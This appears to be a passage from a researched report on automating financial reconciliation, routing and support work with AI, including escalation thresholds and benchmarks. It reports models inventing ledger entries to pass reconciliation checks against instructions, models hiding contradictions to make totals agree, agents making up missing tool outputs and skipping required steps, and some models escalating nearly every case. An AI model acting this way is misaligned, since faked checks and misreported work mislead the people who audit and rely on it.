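The difference in ranking, 0.88 against 0.80, looks small compared with the difference in coverage. At a strict accuracy target, only the highest-scored answers matter, and a few wrong ones among them force the threshold up, which lowers coverage. The gap matters to companies that rent a model because the supplier usually doesn't let them read its internal state, so they would have to rely on the methods in the second or third row of the table.

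Good ranking isn't always enough either. Yu and colleagues built a separate estimator of the river model's errors, and it ranked them slightly better than the model's own confidence did (0.889 against 0.869). But decisions based on the estimator cost more, 0.567 per day against 0.416, where a review costs 1. It sent 44% of days to review, while the rule based on the model's own confidence sent 31%. The costs in their example put the threshold for review at a 1% chance of error on some days, and the estimator had learned from about 1,200 days with roughly 100 errors, which is very little data for telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

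*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probability estimates are wrong. A company that calculates its threshold from costs therefore needs calibrated scores, at least near the threshold. If it instead picks the threshold by testing how accurate the accepted cases are, as Alves and Vermeersch did, the scores only need to rank the cases correctly.

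### Letting the model decide when to escalate

Many companies give an agent instructions and leave it to judge when to ask for help, rather than building a separate gate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models make this judgment, using recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

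In most runs, the researchers also gave the model an accuracy figure for cases of that kind, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This let them study how cautious each model was separately from how well it knew its own accuracy. They estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, so it would usually act on a prediction little better than a coin toss. The thresholds for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were above 100%, so by this estimate they would escalate most cases even if their predictions were always right.

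Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. The threshold was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for a much larger Qwen model. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore multiply its reviewers' workload, or nearly eliminate it, without changing its instructions.

When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models behaved as if they were more accurate than they really were in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. A model's average could hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one type of loan case and 27 points too high for one type of Wikipedia comment.

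DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the behaviour. They set the penalty for a wrong action at four times the penalty for escalating, so a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often two of the models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Tell the model the relative costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
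| Let it reason for longer | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that calculated the error rate from the accuracy figure, multiplied it by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in its training. When it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as escalating.

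The training had taught the model to do the arithmetic but not to estimate how likely it was to be wrong. A company that has measured its loop's accuracy on each kind of case could apply the rule in a line of ordinary code. Without those measurements, the training would help little. Most of the models in the study were small or are now dated, so the specific thresholds matter less than how widely they varied.

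### Stated confidence in stronger agents

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence as a way to choose which cases a person reviews, using 16 more capable systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The agents audited 750 hospital cases. For each case, they searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated their confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. The goal was for the agent and its reviewers together to get at least 76% of cases right with as little review as possible.

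GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. At 10,000 cases a day, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews daily. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better, with a ranking score of 0.68 against 0.60. Across all 16 systems, ranking scores ran from 0.56 to 0.71 and were almost unrelated to accuracy, so a company can't use an accuracy table to find the system that needs the least review.

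Stated confidence was still a weak signal here, though usually more useful than in the small model that Alves and Vermeersch tested. Some systems also gave only a few different values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and the researchers found no suitable threshold for it short of sending every case to review.

When Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that just met the target on the first half of the cases, the results often fell short on the second half. Over a range of targets, only 46% of the thresholds passed a statistical test on the new cases. Aiming 5 percentage points above the target raised this to 95%, although some thresholds passed only by sending every case to review. Using the kind of answer as well as the confidence also helped. The agents could reply that the records did not settle the question, and these replies were right only 49% of the time, against 76% for a plain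 yes or no. Always escalating them cut the average share of cases under review from 53% to 49%, although the researchers had expected such a blunt rule to waste reviewers' time.

Chatrath and colleagues used no human reviewers in this study, but assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the escalated cases right. When they lowered the assumption to 80%, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53% to 76%. Under the earlier rule, which minimises cost, worse reviewers meant fewer reviews. A company with a fixed reliability target instead has to make up for weaker reviewers by using them more often. In this study, even reviewing every case could not raise accuracy above the reviewers' own. A company that sets a target therefore needs to measure its reviewers as well as its agent, particularly since people who rarely see errors tend to miss them.

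### What breaks a gate

A gate that works in testing can fail when the inputs change. Alves and Vermeersch applied their best gate, without adjusting it, to six sets of questions it had not been trained on. With the threshold at 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%, so the error rate more than doubled. When they chose a new threshold to restore 95% accuracy, only 21% of answers passed, compared with 62% before. Part of the fall came from the language model, which answered only 65% of the new questions correctly.

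Yu and colleagues saw a worse failure when they applied their river model to ten other measuring stations. The model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station, but a gate based on its own confidence sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. Another check, which measured how far each day's measurements were from the training data, flagged every day at every station, so everything went to review. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, provided that the reviewers were perfect and there were enough of them. An accounts department that had to review all 10,000 of the day's cases would have a backlog.

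Such a check can't detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same. In the $45,000 invoice case, for example, the agent could have been highly confident while following the outdated procedure.

A single threshold also fails when some errors cost much more than others. In Yu and colleagues' example, missing a day that is dangerous for salmon costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm costs three times as much. With a perfect reviewer, the loop should escalate a prediction of "safe" if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prediction of "dangerous" only if that chance is above 33%. For invoices, suppose wrongly paying one loses $1,000 and wrongly holding one costs $20 in apologies and late fees. The careful $2 reviewer should then see payments with more than a 0.25% chance of error and holds with more than a 12.5% chance. A 5% threshold for both would let through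 many risky payments and waste reviews on low-cost delays. Lonkar likewise concludes that fields on a financial document need different thresholds when their errors have different consequences.

The loss from an error is hardest to estimate when later actions depend on it. Suppose a loop updates a supplier's bank details from an email, and a mistake sends each later payment to the wrong account, losing $50 each time. If 20 payments go out before anyone notices, the loss is $1,000, and the threshold for reviewing the update falls from 5% to 0.25%. A gate on the payments may not help, because each payment matches the stored details and gets a high score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this kind of spreading failure a cross-layer cascade.

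There is less evidence about gates for work of this kind. The experiments above all placed the gate after a single answer or a finished audit, so Chatrath and colleagues could try many thresholds on the same saved runs. If a person can step in partway through a case, the agent's later steps change, and the researchers would have to rerun the case for each version of the gate, which they left for future work. Meanwhile, a company can put its strictest gate on the actions that later ones rely on, for example by letting the loop pay routine invoices but escalating every change to a supplier's bank details.

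## Matching and reconciling financial records

A company's accounts start each month from the balances the previous month ended with, so later entries rely on almost every earlier one. Bookkeepers guard against errors by reconciling the company's ledger with an outside record, usually the bank's. Software can do much of this matching by fixed rules, without AI.

### A bank reconciliation, step by step

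Suppose a company's ledger and its bank both show a balance of $10,000 at the start of the week. Five transactions then appear on the bank statement.

| Bank statement | Company's records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 from Alder, reference 101 | Invoice 101 to Alder for $1,200 | Exact match |
| $2,485 from Birch, reference 102 | Invoice 102 to Birch for $2,500 | Match within tolerance |
| $1,700 from Cedar, no reference | Unpaid invoices to Cedar for $900, $800 and $450 | One payment for two invoices |
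| $600 from Dale, no reference | Unpaid invoices to Dale for $600, $350 and $250 | Ambiguous |
| $45 taken by the bank | Nothing | Unmatched |

The software starts with its strictest rule, which pairs records that have the same customer, reference and amount. This matches Alder's payment and leaves fewer records for the looser rules to compare.

Next the software allows a small difference, say up to $20. Birch's payment is $15 short, perhaps because another bank deducted a fee on the way, so the software closes the invoice and records the $15 as a bank charge. The tolerance saves a lot of work, but a customer who finds out about it can underpay every invoice by $19.

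The software then looks for groups of invoices that add up to one payment. Cedar's $1,700 can only be the $900 and $800 invoices together. This step becomes unreliable if the search is too wide. Twenty unpaid invoices can be combined in over a million ways. If their amounts are random figures up to $1,000, about three of those combinations will equal any given payment near $5,000 by chance. Allowing a difference of $1 either way raises the number of matches to about 650. Well-designed software therefore searches only within one customer's invoices and a short range of dates.

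Suppose a customer, Dale, has open invoices for $600, $350 and $250 and pays $600. The payment could cover the first invoice or the other two together. Dale still owes $600 either way, and the bank balance is the same, so checking totals can't show which match is right. If the invoices have different due dates, a wrong match could lead the company to charge a late fee on an invoice Dale has already paid. The automated process should flag the payment as an exception so that someone can ask Dale which invoices it was for.

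The bookkeeper then has to explain any transactions that remain unmatched. Here the bank took a $45 monthly fee that the company hadn't recorded, so the bookkeeper adds it to the ledger. Other transactions are unmatched only because of timing, such as a cheque that a supplier hasn't cashed yet. Once every transaction appears in both records, both show $15,940. If the software has a rule for recognising the monthly fee, it can complete four of the five transactions by itself.

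### The three-way match

To check a supplier's invoice, software compares it line by line with the order and the delivery record, which is called a three-way match. The software checks that the order exists, that the invoice price is no higher than agreed and that the company has received everything it is paying for. It also subtracts anything the supplier has already billed.

Suppose a company orders 100 chairs at $50 each, the warehouse records 90, and the supplier sends an invoice for $5,000. The invoice matches the order, so only the delivery record shows the problem. A fixed rule can find the discrepancy and either hold the invoice or pay $4,500, but it can't explain what happened to the other ten chairs. They may be on a later lorry, or somebody may have miscounted.

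Some companies now use agents for this follow-up. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* lists one agent that resolves discrepancies between goods received and invoices, and another that matches invoices between companies in the same group and proposes how to settle differences. Such agents may struggle when a delivery record is out of date. In *AGIBenchmark*, most of the models that could complete the match struggled in this situation. Companies often have different people order, receive and pay for goods to keep the three records independent.

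### How totals can agree when the books are wrong

Reconciliation looks ideal for an unattended loop because the check is easy, quick and exact to the cent, but it can miss errors that cancel out. The same is true of the check built into bookkeeping, which records every amount as a debit to one account and a credit to another, so total debits must equal total credits. For example, if a loop credits Alder with $90 too much and Birch with $90 too little, the total is still correct even though both customers' accounts are wrong.

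The total can also be right when the money is in the wrong account. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a set of bookkeeping tasks from the data company Mercor, describes an invented law firm with $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees on a client's case. The fees belonged in an asset account for costs advanced to clients, but the books listed them as an ordinary expense. An agent running Muse Spark 1.1 compared the two records of client advances, found $0.00 in both and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. The records agreed because both left out the $23,500. The agent had not opened the document that settled how to treat the fees.

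Finally, a loop can make totals agree by inventing an entry. In the bank example, it could record the unexplained $45 as office supplies, and the books would balance. The research company Penrose saw this in 2025 when it had AI models keep a real company's books. According to a passage from its write-up quoted on frontpage, a Hacker News mirror, models could pass the reconciliation checks by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones, although their instructions explicitly forbade it. Human bookkeepers do this too, and a commenter in the same discussion noted that such an entry is usually called a plug.

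### FinBalance

Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, tested whether models could turn a business's documents into finished accounts. Their program generates invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents, some of them irrelevant, for invented businesses in eight industries, and works out the correct accounts. They gave six models 710 bundles of these documents. In 480 bundles the documents were consistent, and the model had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and report a balance sheet (what the business owns and owes). The other 230 contained a planted contradiction, such as a customer who avoided sales tax using an expired exemption certificate. For these, the model had to identify the type of contradiction and leave the accounts blank.

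The researchers scored each balance sheet the model reported. They also ran the model's journal entries through a fixed ledger program and scored the resulting balance sheet.

| Model | Reported balance sheet exactly right | Balance sheet right when replayed from the entries | Entries submitted, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
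| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

For four of the models, the replayed score was 26 to 41 percentage points higher than the reported one. They had often chosen the right accounts and amounts but then failed to add them up. That failure is easier to fix than a wrong account or amount, because accounting software does the adding anyway. Even with that help, the best model got only 54.8% of balance sheets right. Gemini 3 Flash reported about nine in ten balance sheets correctly at the lowest level of complexity and almost none at the highest.

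None of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and ran at a low reasoning setting, while the other five ran with no reasoning. This difference in reasoning may be why only GPT-5 managed to both submit most of the entries and add them up consistently.

Citations were a separate weakness. Tumpati and colleagues examined them most closely for Gemini 3 Flash, on a smaller set of 143 bundles. Of the entries with the correct accounts and amount, 52% had incorrect citations. The scoring was strict, since an entry that cited the invoice but left out a required exchange-rate notice counted as wrong. Firmer instructions to cite carefully lowered the error rate by only 1.4 points, whereas removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. An auditor who follows a citation to the wrong document can't confirm the entry, even if the amount is right.

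The models did better at noticing contradictions. Across all six, they flagged a contradiction in 80% of attempts and also named the right type in 72%. They named the right type 98% of the time when a bank statement's closing balance didn't fit its transactions, but only 23% of the time when the supplier's documents didn't support a claim to recover tax. When an invoice's own figures didn't add up, they named the right type only 60% of the time, although a spreadsheet formula would find that error every time.

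### Why ledger feedback hid contradictions

Tumpati and colleagues then showed three of the models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries. For instance, the feedback might show that a model had reported current assets of $48,500 when its entries implied $51,300. The model could revise once and was not given the correct answer. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

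The same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictions. If a model had missed the contradiction in its first answer, the feedback pointed it to a gap between totals, and the model tried to close the gap instead of questioning the documents. Of the 23 contradictory bundles in the smaller set, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified 12 fewer after feedback (a fall of 52 points), Qwen 4 fewer (17 points) and Gemini 3 Flash 3 fewer (13 points). With so few bundles, Gemini's fall could easily be chance. After a second round of feedback, its loss grew to 5 bundles, which was statistically significant, while its balance sheets improved by only about 3 more points.

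The models that invented transactions for Penrose were under similar pressure, since they also had to make the numbers agree before moving on. A company could reduce the risk by having the loop check for contradictions in a separate step, before the model sees any totals.

### Errors that build up over a year

*FinBalance* starts each case with correct opening balances, whereas an automated system that keeps a company's books starts each month with the balances it produced the month before, including any errors.

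Penrose's test, AccountingBench, evaluated AI models on a year of records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later in the year, they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before correctly interpreting the source data, then had trouble correcting the entries.

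New errors of 1% a month would add up to only about 12% over a year, so later months seem to have added larger errors than the first. One likely reason is that models rely on their earlier mistakes when they file new transactions. If a model files a software subscription under rent in January and looks up that entry in February, it will probably file the subscription under rent again. The monthly reconciliation should have stopped errors from building up, but it couldn't when models invented entries to pass it.

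These were 2025 models, and Penrose does not appear to have published a rerun with newer ones, so the 15% figure is a poor guide to how far a current model would drift. Drift is still a problem for any loop that builds on its own past entries.

### Results from newer models

*The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*, from the accounting software company DualEntry, tests new models as they come out on 101 invented tasks. A model passes a task if it succeeds in at least two of three attempts. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Argon share the top score of 91.1%, and Argon succeeded all three times on 86.1% of the tasks. On the 12 bank reconciliation tasks, models passed between 8 and 12, and Argon passed 9.

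The tasks are short. One example gives the bank balance as $8,200, the ledger balance as $9,700 and a deposit in transit as $1,500, so the model only has to add two numbers. In real reconciliation, most of the work is finding the deposit. An answer can also pass with a score of 0.8 out of 1, so some passing answers contain mistakes.

The general level of the scores matters more than the ranking, because with 101 tasks, chance alone could move a score by roughly 7 points either way. Two of the strongest models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, scored only 81.2% and 78.2%. In April, the best model had scored 79.2% overall and just 50% on month-end close (completing a month's accounts), according to DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark*. DualEntry has since released a new version of the test, so comparing the April scores with the later ones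 doesn't give a clean measure of progress.

Scores were much lower on *APEX-Accounting*, where the model has to find the files it needs, an average of 7.5 per task. Benchek and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, met 56.4% of the grading criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks perfectly in all eight attempts. Mercor chose the tasks partly because three leading models scored low on them, so they are harder than average office work. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports a top score of 71.5% on a later version with 100 tasks, but concludes that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books".

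Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the top three models and found that reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of each model's failures, while none were errors in using tools. Typically, a model found the documents it needed but relied on the wrong one. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

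Accountants make many mistakes too. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, another Mercor study, Barton (2026) gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of the *APEX-Accounting* tasks. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. The study covered only four well-defined tasks, but it suggests that a current model may do better than a junior accountant when the task's requirements are clear. Sending an exception to a junior accountant therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

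### Which parts can run unattended

The safest part of reconciliation to run unattended is fixed-rule matching, which covers exact matches, small differences within a set limit, and groups of invoices when only one combination fits. AI is most useful for reading documents that fixed rules can't process.

Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, compared ways of combining fixed rules with AI. They planted errors in the books of 60 invented Brazilian companies and scored each method by the expected fines for errors it missed plus the cost of chasing false alarms. Adding an AI agent to a strong set of rules produced 9 more correct findings and 123 more false alarms. The average cost fell slightly, though the drop could be chance, and the cost rose for 45 of the 54 companies where the agent made a difference. Using the same model only to transcribe scanned pages, and leaving the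 checking to the rules, cost less than using the agent for 54 companies and more for none.

Rules miss whatever their author didn't foresee. In a further test with reworded documents, the fixed rules missed all 15 errors that depended on a delivery date with the month spelled out, while an agent found all 15. But the agent found only 20 of 45 errors where the new wording changed more than a date format, and the researchers note that an updated rule would have caught every one of them. They call these results exploratory because a safeguard on their scoring failed.

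Drafting entries also suits an unattended loop, provided that a draft changes nothing until a separate step posts it to the ledger. The replayed scores in *FinBalance* suggest that even modest models often pick the right accounts and amounts. MIT Sloan reports that accountants using software that classifies transactions finish monthly closes 7.5 days faster and have moved about 8.5% of their time away from data entry. For simple, repeated entries such as the bank's monthly fee, a fixed rule can check the draft and post it.

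Contradictory documents should still go to a person. Someone has to decide which document is right, often by asking a supplier or a colleague, and the choice may not affect any total. The loop also needs a safe way to leave a question open, or it will be more likely to invent an answer. Accountants use a suspense account for this, a temporary place for money they can't yet explain. The loop could put Dale's $600 there and continue with the other payments, but it should not be able to clear the account itself.

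## Routing and sorting

Routing is relatively safe to automate because a wrongly routed letter usually reaches somebody who can see that it belongs elsewhere, whereas a wrongly matched payment can sit in a company's accounts for months. Post offices have automated routing for decades, and the US Postal Service's figures show what happened to the exceptions as its machines improved.

### Thirty years of unreadable addresses

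A mail-sorting machine photographs each envelope, reads the address and prints a barcode for later machines to read. Since 1994, when the software can't read an address, the US Postal Service has sent the picture to a remote encoding centre, where people called keyers view it on a screen and type in the address. The barcode then goes back to the sorting plant electronically, and the letter continues by machine. The software often passes along the part of the address it could read, according to USPS's *Postal Operations*, so the keyer may need only a few keystrokes. *The Postal Record* (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union, reports that keyers have about four seconds per image.

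When USPS's remote encoding centres opened, machines could read only 2% of handwritten addresses (USPS, *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center*, 2009). Keyers processed 19 billion images in 1997 (The Salt Lake Tribune, *The first and last of its kind*, 2016), or about 52 million a day. By 2024 they were processing 2.3 million a day (USPS, *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone*, 2024), about 96% fewer.

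| Period | Addresses the machines could read | Images sent to people each day | Centres open | Keyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Under half | About 52 million | 55 | About 32,000 at the peak |
| 2009 | 95% | No figure | 5 | No figure |
| 2022 | No figure | 3 million | 1 | About 870 |
| 2024 | About 99% | 2.3 million | 1 | About 730 |

Better machine reading was only part of the cause, since people also send far fewer handwritten letters. Still, even small improvements in reading greatly affected the keyers. Raising the share of mail read by machine from 95% to 99% cuts the share left for people by four-fifths.

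The centre's manager told The Postal Record that the machines took the easy mail and left keyers with images that took longer to decipher. One envelope had a ZIP code but no street address, only a description of a yellow house across from a gas station. The keyer sent it to the post office for that ZIP code, hoping someone there would recognise the house. An automated loop can likewise route an item as far as it reliably can and leave the rest to someone with local knowledge. Canada Post sent representatives to look at the American system and decided to require printed addresses instead, which removes many exceptions before they reach a machine.

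The Postal Service intended the centres to be temporary, and the Tribune reported in 1994 that the first would run for ten years. That centre was hiring another 100 keyers in 2022 and was still open in 2024. Keyers have also labelled images for AI, which helps reduce the number of exceptions they have to handle.

### What a misrouted item costs

Between March and September 2020, the Postal Service misrouted almost 73 million First-Class letters, or 0.15% of those it processed, according to its inspector general (USPS OIG, 2023). That is about 340,000 letters a day, when the service was short of staff. Possible causes include misreading and a worker loading a tray of correctly sorted letters onto the wrong lorry. According to USPS's *Postal Facts*, one of the service's sorters for small packages handles 3,400 an hour with 99.95% accuracy, which means fewer than two errors an hour.

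Most of these errors cost little because someone sends the item on, and the same is true in an office. Suppose a company receives 1,000 messages a day and its loop sends 30 of them to the wrong desk. If redirecting each one takes $2 of staff time, the errors cost $60 a day. A clerk who spent 30 seconds sorting each message would need more than eight hours, which costs about $210 at $25 an hour. Even if the clerk never made a mistake, the loop would be cheaper until it misrouted more than about 100 messages a day.

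The calculation assumes that staff at the wrong desk notice the mistake quickly and that the delay does no harm. Neither assumption holds if a customer reports that a stranger is using her bank card and the loop files the message as a general question about cards. The general desk handles card questions, so nobody will notice the mistake until someone reads the message. If that takes two days and the thief spends $400 a day, the error costs $800, as much as 400 ordinary misroutings.

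Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of error. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages are urgent, a loop that files everything as ordinary is 99% accurate but misses every urgent one. The company needs to measure the share of urgent messages the loop catches. The threshold rule also implies that the company should escalate a message on a much weaker suspicion that it is urgent than it would need for an ordinary routing doubt.

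Classing dangerous goods as safe is worse than an ordinary routing error because it may go unnoticed. A box of lithium batteries with an ordinary label can travel in the wrong part of an aircraft and still arrive at the right address. The people who handle it rely on the label and don't open the box, so the company may learn of the error only if there is a fire. Classing safe goods as dangerous adds some packaging and paperwork.

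Even minor routing errors need a procedure for correcting them. If a desk returns a message and the loop processes the same text again, it will probably send the message to the same wrong desk. A returned message should therefore go to a person, or the loop should at least exclude the desk that rejected it.

### How T-Tech automated customer support

T-Tech's customer-support system routes messages, looks up accounts, fills in forms, replies to customers and closes conversations. Borovkov and colleagues describe how the company moved these actions from people to software. Automating a new type of request takes about two weeks.

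The company logged its operators' work for at least a week, including what they could see at each step, such as the customer's profile and the last 30 chat messages. The researchers then trained a small language model (7 billion parameters) to predict an operator's next action.

In the second stage, the model carried out harmless steps by itself, such as opening a screen, and suggested the rest. When an operator rejected a suggestion and did something else, the system saved the operator's action as a correction. Training on 40,000 corrections raised the model's accuracy on difficult cases (where operators had overruled it) from 15% to 26%. Its accuracy on ordinary cases stayed at 71%. The model still got most difficult cases wrong, so the company needed a way to recognise them.

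A second model, called a critic, estimated how likely an operator was to accept a given action. The researchers trained it on the operators' acceptances and rejections. In the final stage, the system acted alone on actions that passed a confidence gate, which the researchers set so that operators would accept most of them (for example, 90%).

Even with a 90% target, if a session needs three such actions and each has a 10% chance of being one an operator would reject, about 27% of sessions will contain at least one. But many rejections were matters of taste. Borovkov and colleagues examined samples from 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that about 43% were real model errors and 37% were acceptable. In some of the acceptable cases, the operator only wanted softer wording or an optional extra check. The critic therefore learns some of the operators' habits along with their judgement,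 which probably makes it too cautious.

Borovkov and colleagues also gave larger, general-purpose models the same information without the training. GPT-5.2 chose the same kind of action as the operator 43% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 48%, against 79% for the small trained model. The test measured agreement with operators, so some reasonable alternatives counted as wrong, and it did not include agents with the company's procedures built in. Still, the gap suggests that much of the job consisted of local practice that a person or model from outside the company would have to learn.

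### What the trials found

The company ran three trials that randomly assigned customers to one of two versions of the service. Each trial measured the average time operators spent per customer, counting a fully automated session as zero.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Operator time before | Operator time after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only, against the automated system | 15,500 | 227 seconds | 139 seconds | 39% |
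| Older scripted chatbot, against the automated system | 77,000 | 125 seconds | 105 seconds | 16% |
| Person confirms the end of each session, against no confirmation | 17,000 | 188 seconds | 150 seconds | 20% |

Borovkov and colleagues report the last reduction as 25%, but the averages give 20%. They may have divided the saving by the later time instead of the earlier one, which gives 25%.

The system completed 45% of sessions alone, but some of these may not have been successes, because a session also counted as automated if the customer stopped replying. A customer who gave up in frustration would be counted the same way as one whose problem was solved.

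The sessions left for people seem to have been harder than average. If the automated 45% had been typical, operator time should have fallen by 45%, from 227 seconds to about 125, but it fell only to 139. That works out to about 253 seconds for each session people still handled. The estimate is rough because the company measured time per customer and automation per session, but it fits what happened to the postal keyers. The gain over the scripted chatbot was smaller, since fixed rules had already taken over some of the easy work.

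None of the trials found a significant change in quality. Trained evaluators scored random samples of 400 chats a day from 0 to 100 without knowing how the company had handled them. That is enough to estimate a day's average to within about 3 points, but not to detect rare serious failures. If automation cut the score of one chat in 500 from 100 to 0, the average would fall by only 0.2 points. The evaluators' form has separate entries for failures to escalate with and without critical consequences. Borovkov and colleagues don't report a count of the critical ones, which would be a better measure of safety than the average.

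The paper also gives two accounts of who approves messages to customers. Its description of the final stage says the system sends any message that the critic scores highly enough, but its ethics statement lists sending messages among the actions that require explicit human approval. The 45% figure fits the first account better, since a session that needed an operator's approval would not have run without an operator.

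### SOP-Bench: following a written procedure

T-Tech's model learned from watching people, whereas *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could work from a standard operating procedure. Experts at Amazon and elsewhere wrote 13 procedures for work such as checking a business's identity, classifying dangerous goods and sorting sellers' emails by intent. AI models generated a total of 2,411 cases and the software tools for these procedures, and people checked the results.

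For each case, the agent receives the procedure, the details of the case and a list of tools. In the content-flagging procedure, for example, it must calculate the chance that a user is a bot, a trust score for the user and the severity of the post, then combine them to choose a penalty, from removing the post to banning the user. Each tool needs several inputs, and the agent must use them in the right order because later tools depend on earlier results. The agent passes if its final answer matches the answer key.

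Nandi and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), Schabert and Peters later ran newer open-weight models on most of the same procedures. The right-hand column below gives the range for the three larger ones, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5.

| Procedure | Best result in Nandi and colleagues | Three models in Schabert and Peters |
|---|---|---|
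| Patient intake | 100% | 48–98% |
| Aircraft inspection | 99% | 79–88% |
| Email intent | 99% | 86–92% |
| Referral abuse, simple version | 98% | 99–100% |
| Referral abuse, complex version | 98% | 94–96% |
| Video classification | 95% | 81–84% |
| Dangerous goods | 87% | 95–96% |
| Traffic spoofing | 86% | 9–52% |
| Customer service | 79% | 82–92% |
| Warehouse inspection | 69% | Left out |
| Content flagging | 60% | 89–99% |
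| Video annotation | 58% | Left out |
| Business identity checks | 58% (57% in the abstract) | 41–50% |

The columns are not directly comparable because Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures to be more explicit and counted a right answer only if the agent had used at least half of the expected tools. Neither column includes any of the strongest models of late 2026, so current agents would probably do better.

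### Why the scores vary so much

How easy a procedure looks to people is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. In the first version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), experts rated the difficulty of ten procedures, and their ratings had almost no relation to the two agents' success. The experts rated patient intake the easiest, but both agents failed every case, though the best agent a year later passed them all.

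The wording of the procedure matters more. Schabert and Peters ran DeepSeek V3.2 on the original procedures and on versions that named the tool for each step, gave exact thresholds and covered unusual cases. Its average success rate rose from 61% to 83%. Adding words like "must" alone made little difference. Clearer wording may also explain much of the improvement in content flagging, where the original procedure left thresholds and criteria open to interpretation.

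An agent's tools also affect how reliably it works. The video annotation procedure offers 26 tools, but the agent needs only six. When Nandi and colleagues removed the other 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 21% to 37%. In the first version of the test, when the tool for calculating trust scores failed, an agent sometimes made up a score between 0 and 100 and carried on.

Some of the variation comes from the software around the model. Claude 4 Opus passed 45% of aircraft inspection tasks when it called tools in a loop, and 97% when run by a different program that prompted it to write out its reasoning between calls. A company that tested only the first setup might have concluded that the model couldn't do this work reliably.

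The test also has errors. Schabert and Peters found that the barcode tool in the warehouse procedure gave results that contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could score no more than 59%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored higher when it ignored the tool and read the barcode result from the case details than when it followed the procedure.

Agents also take shortcuts when the procedure is sound. Kimi K2.5 got 71 of 90 business identity checks right, or 79%, but in 34 of those it used fewer than half of the expected tools. Only the other 37 counted, so its score was 41%. A bank that looked only at the answers would think the checks were nearly twice as reliable as they were. Giving the agent one step at a time almost eliminated these shortcuts.

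### Which steps the software took over

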